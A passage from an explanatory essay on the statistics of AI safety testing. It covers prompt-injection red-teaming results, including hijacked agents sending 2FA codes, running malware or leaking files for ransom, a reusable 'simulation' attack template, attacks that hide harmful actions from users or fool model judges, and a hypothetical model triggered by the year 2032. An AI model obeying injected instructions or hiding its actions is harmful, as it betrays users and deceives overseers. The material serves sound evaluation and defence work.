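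Readers also need to know whether a published figure counts inputs or runs. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, a model from 2023. Of 328 test prompts, four led to a reply that the judge considered more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five replies per prompt and did not publish how many of the 1,640 replies were rated this way. Readers therefore can't calculate the failure rate per reply, which is the rate users experience.

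### When is a new input worth more than another repeat?

For a fixed number of runs $B = Nm$, the variance is $\sigma_b^2/N + \sigma_w^2/B$. The first term shrinks as the number of inputs $N$ grows, and the second stays the same however the tester divides the runs. If new inputs take no extra time or effort to produce, it is therefore best to run each input once. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues with 400 runs, the variance between questions is five times the variance within them. Running 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 questions 40 times each.

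New inputs may not be free. Suppose a run costs $c$ and a new input costs an additional $a$, perhaps because a person has to check that the fuzzer's message still asks for what it should. The tester can then afford $N = C/(a + mc)$ inputs for a budget $C$, and the variance is proportional to

$$\Bigl(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\Bigr)(a + mc).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives the best number of runs per input:

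$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{a}{c} \cdot \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

If each input already has more than $m^*$ runs, the next euro is better spent on a new input. With $\rho = 0.6$ and an input that costs ten times as much as a run, $m^*$ is about 2.6, so two or three runs per input are enough. At the same $\rho$, $m^*$ would reach 20 only if an input cost 600 times as much as a run.

Miller reaches a similar conclusion for questions whose pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for which $\rho$ is one third. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance by a third and six cut it by five ninths, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to make results steadier. On a true-or-false test with evenly spread pass rates, temperature zero would turn each rate into 0 or 1, tripling the part of the variance that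 repeated answers cannot remove.

Repeats are still needed to learn about a particular input, for example to choose stored messages that fail about half the time, or to estimate $\rho$. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least three replies per prompt, but this too is for judging individual prompts. The paper took the majority verdict of 20 replies to each prompt from a small Llama model as the truth, and found that a single reply matched it 92.5% of the time. A majority verdict is a poor target for the email team, because a message that causes mail to be forwarded in 30% of runs would count as safe.

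A few runs of a prompt will usually miss a rare failure, so a tester who judges prompts individually will call too many of them safe. Broadwater's conclusion that testing with few samples systematically underestimates the risk holds in this case, but not for the average failure rate over all prompts. Even one run per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of that average, though more runs would make it more precise.

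### A thousand clean runs on fifty inputs

Suppose the 50 inputs are run 20 times each and nothing fails. The zero-failure formula would give an upper bound of 0.3% with $n = 1{,}000$, or about 3.6% with $n = 81$, the sample size adjusted for the design effect. Kaur advises against using either, the second because the design effect describes variances, while Clopper–Pearson requires an actual count of independent trials. Kaur instead recommends a beta-binomial model, which assumes that failure rates vary across inputs according to a beta distribution.

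With $\rho = 0.6$, the beta-binomial model gives a bound of about 2.1%. If instead some inputs never fail and the rest fail in roughly 60% of runs, $\rho$ is again about 0.6 but the bound is 3.6%. The tester can't use the data to choose between these models, or even to estimate $\rho$, because all 1,000 results are identical.

Counting inputs gives a bound that needs no assumption about $\rho$. None of the 50 inputs failed in any of its 20 runs, so with 95% confidence fewer than 5.8% of all inputs from the same source would fail at least once in 20 runs. The average failure rate per run can't be higher than that share. The bound can't be improved without further assumptions, because the tester could have seen the same results if slightly under 5.8% of inputs always failed and the rest never did. The 950 repeat runs therefore did not lower the bound, while 1,000 different inputs, each run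 once without a failure, would have lowered it to 0.3%.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes rules for what an evaluation may claim, bases its verdict on the number of separate components tested. Its evaluator raised no false alarm on any of 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate, within the 20% tolerance that the paper had fixed beforehand. Counting a component once for each condition it was tested under gives no false alarms in 54 cases and a limit of 5.4%, but the paper presents that figure only as description.

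A fuzzer adds a second layer of clustering, because mutants of the same seed input resemble each other. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured a close analogue in GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by filling templates with different names and numbers. A small model answered 100 problems at a time. The standard deviation of its score was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The intraclass correlation was 0.74. With ten templates, intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time.

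Clustering can be weaker than this. On SWE-bench Verified, whose programming tasks come from 12 software projects, the typical correlation within a project was only about 0.04. Qiu also checked whether a tester could predict the loss of precision in advance by estimating $\rho$ on other questions. For the ten templates, the textbook design effect predicted that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 2.8, but the measured factor was 3.5. The prediction rose to 3.5 after a correction for the large share of available templates used in the 100-template tests. The email team could also estimate $\rho$ from earlier campaigns, as long as those contained some failures. A thousand mutants of ten old injections give precision closer to that from ten independent inputs than from a thousand, and the same reasoning applies to whole mutation families.

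### Stopping when the result looks good

Testers usually watch the results as they come in rather than fixing the number of runs in advance. This makes it tempting to stop as soon as the bound falls below the limit.

Suppose version 4.2 has a failure rate of exactly 1%, so the claim that it is below 1% is false. The tester looks after 299 runs and stops if nothing has failed. Otherwise they continue, stopping at 473 runs if there has been only one failure, at 628 if there have been two, or at 773 if there have been three. At each of these stopping points the ordinary bound falls just below 1%, and a tester who had planned to look only at that point would make a false claim at most 5% of the time. With all four chances to stop, the probability of a false claim is 10.7%. A tester who kept adding runs and checking without limit would eventually make the false claim, because the observed rate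 fluctuates and the bound only has to fall below 1% once.

One repair is to plan the looks and share the permitted error among them. With four looks at 1.25% each, the first needs 437 clean runs instead of 299. Another is to use a method that remains valid however often the tester looks and whenever they stop, which statisticians call anytime-valid. Such methods often take the form of a bet against the claim that the failure rate is 1% or more. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money, multiplies it by 0.999/0.99 (about 1.009) after each clean run, and multiplies it by 0.1 after each failure. If the true rate is 1%, the expected multiplier is

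$$0.99 \times \frac{0.999}{0.99} + 0.01 \times 0.1 = 1,$$

so the bet is fair, and at any higher rate the tester loses money on average. The chance that someone who starts with one unit and makes only fair or losing bets ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore stop and claim a rate below 1% as soon as the money reaches 20. *CELEUS* (2026) uses the same rule for evaluating language models under continuous monitoring: it rejects a hypothesis once the running total, called an e-process, reaches $1/\alpha$, which keeps the chance of ever rejecting a true hypothesis at or below $\alpha$.

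This bet reaches 20 after 332 clean runs, or after 587 runs if one of them fails. The fixed plans needed 299 and 473, so being able to stop at any time takes between a tenth and a quarter more runs here. To obtain an interval, the tester makes a separate bet against every possible failure rate and keeps the rates whose bets have not yet reached 20. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025) traces the theory to Jean Ville's work of 1939 and Herbert Robbins's of 1970. Its use for language models is recent. For example, *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares how soon several betting methods stop on synthetic data.

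A Bayesian who stops as soon as the interval lies below 1% can still make false claims more than 5% of the time, just as the tester with four looks did. Some Bayesians would say that this needs no correction. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) invokes the stopping rule principle, which holds that a Bayesian's beliefs after seeing the data should depend on the data and the prior, not on why the tester stopped. That is correct about belief, but it does not lower the rate of false claims. The paper favours stopping when the interval is narrow enough, wherever it lies. This rule is less open to abuse because a tester cannot hold out for a favourable result.

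Both approaches need the system to stay the same during the campaign and the inputs to arrive in random order. *Knowing When to Stop* warns that Inspect, a common evaluation framework, doesn't shuffle test items by default. A team that starts with its oldest injections, the ones the system defends against best, could stop testing before it reaches the difficult ones. For the bet above, each run should also use a new input, since repeated inputs would not give independent bets.

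### Several bounds at once

The email team will probably want a bound for each of the eight families as well as the overall one. A thousand clean runs on different injections bound the overall rate at 0.3%, but each family has only 125 of those runs, which bound its rate at 2.4%. Bowyer and colleagues similarly argue that when a large benchmark consists of many small parts, its total size does not justify using large-sample formulas for the parts.

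If each of the eight bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is up to 34%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of bounds. Each family then needs 505 clean runs instead of 299 for a bound of 1%, and with 125 clean runs each, the bounds rise from 2.4% to 4.0%. The team needs the correction if it claims that all eight bounds hold, or if it picks out the best-looking family after seeing the results. So does a team that tests twenty sets of instructions for the assistant and reports only the one that passed. *evalci* (2026), a software library, offers such corrections for many models and benchmarks, along with clustered error bars and paired comparisons of two versions.

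### Failures too rare to sample

Sampling reveals little about very rare failures. If an input fails once in a million runs on average, a tester needs about a million runs to expect one failure, and about three million runs without a failure to show that the rate is no higher. Until the first failure appears, the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval is zero, so the tester cannot tell whether the failure is possible.

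Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute a lower bound on the failure rate differently, by searching the possible replies to one fixed prompt. These replies form a tree that branches at every token, and the probability of a partial reply is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to the branches along its path. Once a partial reply is harmful, every continuation counts as harmful too, so the method adds that partial reply's probability to a total and does not search beyond it. The true failure rate is at least this total with certainty, not just with 95% confidence. If the search misses harmful replies, the bound is lower but still valid.

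The tree is too large to search completely, so the method starts with the branches that look most dangerous. Nazeri and colleagues collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies to the prompt and average the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes at each layer) over each group. The difference between the two averages is a direction associated with harm. The search then repeatedly extends the partial reply that scores highest on a combination of probability and similarity to this direction.

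They tried this on requests for dangerous information with small open models, generating only 1,000 tokens per setting. Ordinary sampling found no failures with that budget. For one prompt and Llama 3.2 3B at temperature 0.8, the tree search gave a lower bound of about $6 \times 10^{-7}$, or one harmful reply in 1.7 million, while sampling gave an upper bound of 4.9%. The true rate could be anywhere between these bounds, which differ by a factor of about 80,000. For Microsoft's phi-4, on a different prompt, the best lower bound was $3 \times 10^{-14}$, which in practice shows only that the rate is not zero.

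The comparison is somewhat unfair to sampling, because the upper bounds imply that 1,000 tokens produced only between 11 and about 95 complete replies, and thousands would be feasible. More samples would lower the upper bound, but matching the lower bound would still take a million or more. Nazeri and colleagues describe the result as certification, which seems misleading for a product that should be safe. A lower bound can refute the claim that a failure is impossible or rarer than some limit, but an assurance claim requires an upper bound, for which they still rely on Clopper–Pearson.

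The method also requires more access than a customer of a hosted model usually has, because the bound depends on the probability of each token and the search depends on the activations. A company that runs its own open model could apply it to the email assistant, since nothing the model writes later can unsend a message to an outsider. The company would have to keep the mailbox and all tool responses fixed, and the result would cover only one planted message. Nazeri and colleagues leave distributions of prompts to future work.

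## What does a low failure rate mean when an attacker can try again?

An outsider who wants the email assistant to forward a confidential message can write to it many times. An attempt succeeds when the assistant fails. If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the assistant withstands all $k$ of them with probability $(1-p)^k$. The k-attempt failure rate, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, is therefore

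$$p_k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in $k$ independent attempts is roughly $kp$ when $kp$ is small. At a failure rate of 1%, that chance is 9.6% over ten attempts, 50% over 69 and 63% over a hundred.

A claim that one injection succeeds less than 1% of the time can therefore be true even if an attacker usually succeeds within a hundred messages. To claim that an attacker succeeds less than 1% of the time within $k = 100$ messages, the company needs a failure rate per message below about 0.01%, which takes nearly 30,000 clean runs to show instead of 299. The team can instead run 299 separate campaigns of 100 messages each and require that none succeeds. This takes about the same number of runs, but the messages within a campaign no longer have to be independent, so the simulated attacker can revise each message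 based on the last reply, as a real one would.

### Repeating one message or trying many

The formula assumes a single $p$, but injections differ in how well they work. An attacker who picks one message at random and sends it $k$ times succeeds with probability

$$1 - \mathbb{E}\bigl[(1-p_i)^k\bigr],$$

where $p_i$ is the failure rate of message $i$ and the average runs over all messages. An attacker who picks a new message for every attempt succeeds with probability $1 - (1-\bar p)^k$, where $\bar p$ is the mean failure rate. These agree only if all messages have the same rate.

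Suppose two collections of injections each have a mean failure rate of 0.5%. In the even collection, every injection works 0.5% of the time. In the concentrated collection, one injection in a hundred works half the time and the rest never work.

| Ten attempts with | Even collection | Concentrated collection |
|---|---|---|
| One random message, repeated | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Ten different random messages | 4.9% | 4.9% |
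| The best message, repeated | 4.9% | 99.9% |

The concentrated collection looks safer if the attacker repeats a message blindly, but it is far more dangerous if the attacker can find out which message works. The difference also matters to a company with many customers. If someone picks one message at random from the collection and sends it to 10,000 of them, 50 mailboxes leak on average in either case. With the even collection, around 50 leak nearly every time, whereas with the concentrated one, usually none leak and occasionally about 5,000 do.

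A tester who knows only the mean can still put limits on the result of repeating a message:

$$\bar p \;\le\; 1 - \mathbb{E}\bigl[(1-p_i)^k\bigr] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^k.$$

The lower limit applies when each message either always or never works, and the upper limit when all are equally good. To narrow this range, the tester has to repeat inputs, because one run per input gives the same kind of data for both collections, about one failure in 200 runs. With $m$ runs on an input, of which $c$ fail, an unbiased estimate of its k-attempt failure rate for any $k$ up to $m$ is

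$$1 - \binom{m-c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k},$$

the share of all possible choices of $k$ runs that contain a failure. If one run in 20 fails, the estimate for ten attempts is 50%. Putting the observed 5% into the simple formula would give 40%, which is too low on average. For $k$ larger than $m$, the tester needs a model of how the failure rates are distributed.

### The hijacking experiment of January 2025

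The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured the effects of tailoring attacks and of repeating them. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the tests, which used AgentDojo's simulated tasks and an agent running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024. That model was among the most resistant to hijacking at the time but is now long out of date.

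To tailor the attacks, the institute's staff worked with red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) from the UK AI Security Institute. They developed new attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office environment, then measured them on the remaining tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking environments, which the red-teamers had not used to develop them. Reporting the best of several attacks may inflate the 81% slightly, but can hardly explain a difference of 70 percentage points.

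For the repetition test, the staff chose five things an attacker might want the agent to do:

- send a harmless email to an untrusted recipient
- download and run a malicious program
- send a two-factor authentication code to an untrusted recipient
- send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user is meeting that day
- email out the user's five largest files, delete them and demand a ransom

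The average success rate was 57% on a single attempt, with large differences between the five. It rose to 80% after 25 attempts at each attack.

On average, a fifth of the attacks failed in all 25 attempts. If every attack had worked 57% of the time, the chance of a given attack failing that often would have been less than one in a billion. Even an attack that works only 10% of the time has a 93% chance of getting through at least once in 25 attempts, so most of the attacks that never got through probably had lower success rates than that. Neither average shows that the agent had almost no defence against some attacks but resisted others fairly well. CAISI recommends also reporting results for each task, because leaking a set of files does more damage than sending a harmless email.

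### 272,000 attempts on 13 models

A public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan, with government institutes and several AI developers, produced a much larger set of attempts. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The agents called tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. The attacker controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

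Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that participants broke every model at least once, and that more capable models were not always harder to break.

Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, while real attackers usually know less. But the rates average over beginners and experts, and a few skilled participants accounted for a disproportionate share of the successes, so an expert's rate could well be higher. The requirement to hide the attack also lowers the rates. The most robust models took the harmful action, hidden or not, in 1% to 3% of attempts. This figure is more relevant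 to the email company, because forwarding mail to an outsider breaks its rule whether or not the user notices.

For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Participants were therefore not running out of ideas, although the count includes repeated successes in the same scenario. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of 37 scenarios. If the roughly 12,000 attempts against it had been spread evenly and each had succeeded 0.5% of the time, it would have failed in about 30. The comparison is rough because participants chose their own targets, but it suggests that the model's weaknesses were concentrated in certain scenarios.

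Rerunning successful attacks gives more direct evidence of concentration. An attack that has worked once will work on the next run with an average probability of $\mathbb{E}[p_i^2]/\mathbb{E}[p_i]$, which is 0.5% for the even collection above and 50% for the concentrated one. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks that had broken a model broke it again. The attacks were not a simple random sample, which may have raised the rerun rate somewhat, but hardly from 0.5% to 50%. An attacker may therefore need many attempts to find a good injection, but once they have one, they need only a few more to succeed with it again.

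The attacker also does not have to search on the victim's assistant, and can instead practise on a purchased copy of the same product or even on a different model. The attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of the attacks that broke the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which presented the exchange as a simulation, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. If the email company limits each sender to five messages a day, it prevents blind repetition, but an attacker can still send a message that somebody has perfected elsewhere, which an assurance claim for $k = 5$ random injections would not cover.

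### How system cards report repeated attempts

AI developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its tests and risks. Anthropic's cards give prompt injection results by number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* quotes the following figures, shown here beside what the simple formula predicts from the single-attempt rate:

| Attempts | Reported success | Prediction if every attempt had a 4.7% chance |
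|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The formula is fairly accurate for ten attempts but very inaccurate for a hundred. Of the cases that withstood the first ten attempts, more than half also withstood the next ninety, which implies an average success rate of about 0.65% per further attempt. The rate was this low because the first ten attempts had already succeeded on the easier cases. The Decoder describes the test as a benchmark of very strong attacks, while VentureBeat attributes the same figures to coding environments and to Shade, a Gray Swan tool that adapts its attacks. If VentureBeat is right, the success rate per attempt fell even though Shade was adapting its attacks.

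The card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, uses a newer Gray Swan benchmark. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its results. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% with fifteen. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%. With fifteen attempts, attackers succeeded in 16.5% of cases against Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, and in 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The simple formula predicts 3.0% for Opus 5 and 7.2% for Opus 4.8 at fifteen attempts, so again the later attempts added less than the first, though the gap between the predicted and observed rates is much smaller than for Opus 4.5 at a hundred attempts.

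According to TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, this benchmark has 1,130 stored attacks in 28 scenarios. Stored attacks cannot adapt to the model under test. VentureBeat reports that Shade succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts in coding environments, or 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. Without those safeguards, one adaptive attempt by Shade was at least as likely to succeed as fifteen attempts from the stored set. The scenarios differ, so the comparison is loose, but a reader who saw only the 0.5% would have thought the risk much lower.

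Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 0%. Even if the scenarios were a random sample, that result would only put an upper bound of 2.3% on the share of vulnerable scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matches or beats Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation included, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow certain malicious instructions.

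Success rates for repeated attacks may rest on few test scenarios. SuperAlign, citing Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 on computer use, gives an attack success rate of 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% for 200, or 57.1% for 200 with safeguards. The two rates for 200 attempts match 11 and 8 successes out of 14 scenarios. If there were only 14 scenarios, the 95% interval around the 78.6% would run from 49% to 95%.

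OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 reports average attack success rates. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives 3.77% for the Sol version on indirect injections, which are hidden in material that the agent reads. With that average, the chance that at least one of fifteen repeats of the same attack succeeds could be anywhere from 3.8% to 44%. The average is enough to predict how many of a large number of attacks will succeed, but not how long one assistant will resist an attacker who keeps trying.

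### Forecasting failures that testing has not shown

A model in wide use may process billions of queries a day, compared with a few thousand in a test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures at the larger scale. If $n$ different queries each run once, the probability of at least one failure is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

The queries with the highest failure rates often dominate this product, and a small test will probably not include them. The method therefore extrapolates from the worst queries in the test:

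1. The tester draws $m$ queries at random and measures the failure rate $p_i$ of each, even where it is tiny.
2. A formula converts each rate into a score, $\psi_i = -\ln(-\ln p_i)$, which rises with $p_i$.
3. The tester takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries above it.
4. Extending the line to a share of $1/n$ gives the failure rate to expect from the worst of $n$ queries.

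The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. If $Q(n)$ is the failure rate that only one query in $n$ exceeds, the line is equivalent to

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-\beta},$$

with constants $C$ and $\beta$ taken from the fit. Suppose that one injection in a hundred has a failure rate above $10^{-8}$, and one in a thousand has a rate above $10^{-6}$. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. With another tenfold increase it shrinks by a quarter again, to 4.5, and then to about 3.4. Among 100,000 injections, the tester should therefore expect one that works about once in 2,400 runs, although nothing in a test of a thousand came close.

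A failure rate of $10^{-8}$ is too low to measure by counting failures. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead computed the probability of one specific harmful reply from the model's token probabilities. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested the method on Claude models that are now several generations old. From 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest failure rate of any single request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The simpler method they used for comparison, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time.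 Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, reports a better result for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, with 86% within a factor of ten.

In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that revealed the dangerous information. Their forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, although the failure rates were higher and therefore easier to forecast.

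The forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that attackers don't adapt. Jones and colleagues checked them on deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, so a forecast for billions of queries would go well beyond the evidence. The forecasts also need a gradual tail to extrapolate. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A test without that cue would show no sign of the failure. Hilton considers methods that examine the model's internals more promising than sampling for such cases.

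The method is a good way for the email team to decide where to test more. If the forecast for translated injections rises much faster than the one for paraphrases, the next few thousand runs should go to translation. The method cannot supply the limit in an assurance claim, because it has no stated confidence level and a third of the forecasts were too low.

### How many attempts until the first failure?

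Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, do attach a guarantee to their predictions. They count the number of replies $T$ that a model gives to a prompt up to and including the first unsafe one. If the replies are independent and each is unsafe with probability $p$, then $T$ follows the geometric distribution, and

$$\Pr[T \le k] = 1-(1-p)^k,$$

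which is the k-attempt failure rate again. Working with $T$ has the advantage that it still makes sense when replies depend on earlier ones, or when an attacker revises the prompt between attempts.

The aim is to find a number $\hat L(x)$ for each prompt $x$ such that, for at least 90% of future prompts, the first failure comes no earlier than attempt $\hat L(x)$. Many prompts produce no failure within any practical number of runs, so Davidov and colleagues use survival analysis, which medical statisticians use when a trial ends before all the patients have died. First, they train a model to predict from the text of a prompt how many attempts it will withstand. They then check the predictions on a separate set of prompts. For each of these, they use a weighted random draw to decide whether to sample replies up to the predicted number or skip the prompt. Prompts with a small chance of selection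 count for more when selected, which corrects for those skipped. Finally, they adjust the predictions until the estimated share of prompts that fail earlier than predicted is at most 10%.

The experiment tested the method on about 99,000 sentence openings from a collection designed to provoke toxic language. A small open model, Llama 3.2 1B, completed the sentences, producing about 30 million replies, and an automatic classifier judged them. Across all the sampling budgets tested, the share of prompts that took at least as many attempts as predicted to produce a toxic reply was close to the 90% target. Without the final adjustment, the predictions were much too cautious. A cruder way of spreading the samples over prompts gave bounds that were too high at small budgets.

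The guarantee holds for any model, however poor the initial predictions are, with some allowance for the limited number of prompts used to check them. It requires future prompts to come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and the tester must fix the number of samples for each prompt before seeing any replies. The tester could use a whole attack campaign as the unit instead of a fixed prompt, but the guarantee would then hold only if future attackers revised their messages in the same way as the simulated ones.

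The 90% is also an average over all prompts. Up to a tenth of them may fail sooner than predicted, possibly on the first attempt. Davidov and colleagues suggest using the bounds to set usage limits or to decide which prompts need stronger checks, but warn that the guarantee does not hold for a group of prompts selected by their bounds. If the email company relaxed its checks on messages predicted to be safe for at least a thousand attempts, far more than a tenth of those messages might fail early.

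## How far does an unreliable judge change the result?

If the email assistant breaks its rule in 0.5% of runs, and the judge catches 90% of these failures but also flags 1% of the other runs, the tester will measure a failure rate of about 1.4%. More than two thirds of the recorded failures will be false alarms. A judge that misses many failures can instead let an unsafe assistant pass the test. The tester can correct for both kinds of error if they know the error rates, but measuring those rates requires labelled examples, and a new kind of attack may change them.

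### What different judges get wrong

The search of the outgoing mail log and AgentDojo's inspection of its simulated environment are both state checks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that such checks avoid the unreliability of model judges. The same log always gets the same verdict, but the verdict can be wrong. *AgentArmor* (2025) describes an attack meant to send all of a user's unread mail to the attacker. If the agent leaves out one message or misspells the address, AgentDojo's check records the attack as a failure. The email company would count the attack as a success if nineteen of twenty confidential messages had gone out.

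*Render Before Reading* (2026) reports a second, relaxed success rate that also counts attempts at the harmful action with wrong or incomplete details. Four of the five prompt injection benchmarks reviewed in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) rely mainly on strict pass-or-fail checks, which can miss such attempts, so their attack success rates are probably too low.

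State checks can also count inaction as good behaviour. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a finding that agents doing nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) recommends target states too complex to reach by a trivial change. In *Render Before Reading*, no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default instructions, but the agent had often put off payments when details were missing. The experimenters then told it to act without asking for clarification.

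A text match looks for particular words or phrases, such as those that usually occur in refusals. It takes little compute and is repeatable, but it checks only the wording. A search for the word "confidential" in outgoing mail would miss a paraphrased secret and flag a harmless footer that contains the word.

A model judge reads the whole record of a run and compares it with written criteria, so it could detect a confidential message pasted into a calendar invitation. Its verdict may vary between readings of the same record, and may depend on tone or length instead of content. The judge may also read the planted injection, which could affect its verdict. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made judges pass every harmful reply.

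Human reviewers usually provide the reference for the other judges, but they also disagree with each other. *A Coin Flip for Safety* rechecked 90 labels from hired reviewers and agreed with 95% of them on whether the reply was harmful. That agreement is good, but a 5% error rate on harmless runs would be ten times the assistant's failure rate.

These judges may measure different things. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) separates whether an agent handled its task, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to commit to an action. An assistant could write a perfect summary and still forward the mail. Similarly, the agents in SSCBench could make the same false claim whether or not they had seen the contrary evidence.

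### From the observed rate to the true one

A judge's sensitivity, $Se$, is the probability that it flags a run that failed. Its specificity, $Sp$, is the probability that it passes a run that did not. If the true failure rate is $p$, the judge flags a share $q$ of all runs:

$$q = p \cdot Se + (1-p)(1-Sp).$$

In the example, 10,000 runs contain 50 failures, and the judge catches 45 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 9,950 runs, which is about 100. In total it flags about 145 runs, or 1.4% of all runs, and 69% of those flagged are false alarms. Most of the flagged runs in the Go-Explore study were also false alarms.

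Even a perfect assistant would show a failure rate of 1% with this judge. No number of runs could therefore support a limit below 1% without a correction, which comes from solving the equation for $p$:

$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges. With the numbers above, it corrects the measured rate of 1.445% to the true rate of 0.5%.

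Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the direction of the error depends on the true failure rate. This judge overstates the failure rate when the true rate is below 9.1% and understates it when the true rate is higher. An assistant that fails half the time would appear to fail in 45.5% of runs.

For an assurance claim, missed failures are the greater danger. Consider 300 runs with no flagged failures and a judge that catches only 60% of failures. The clean runs put the rate of *flagged* failures below 0.99%, with 95% confidence. Since $q$ is at least $p \cdot Se$, the true rate is below

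$$\frac{0.99\%}{0.6} \approx 1.7\%.$$

This holds whatever the false-alarm rate. Getting the bound back down to 1% takes 498 clean runs instead of 299. The correction formula doesn't help here, because with a false-alarm rate of 1% it would give a failure rate of −1.7% for zero flagged runs.

### The labelled sample has its own uncertainty

Testers estimate sensitivity and specificity from runs that people have labelled. If $n$ is the number of test runs, $m_0$ the number of labelled runs without a failure and $m_1$ the number with one, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

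$$\frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + p^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}.$$

Lee and colleagues base their confidence intervals on this formula. With 10,000 test runs, 200 labelled runs with a failure and 200 without, the standard error in the example is 0.8 percentage points, which is too large to estimate a rate of 0.5%. About 97% of the variance comes from the labelled runs without a failure. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a small pilot sample, then labelling more runs of whichever kind reduces the uncertainty most.

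When failures are rare, having a person review every flagged run is simpler. The example has only about 145 flagged runs, and once the reviewer removes the false alarms, the judge's specificity is almost irrelevant.

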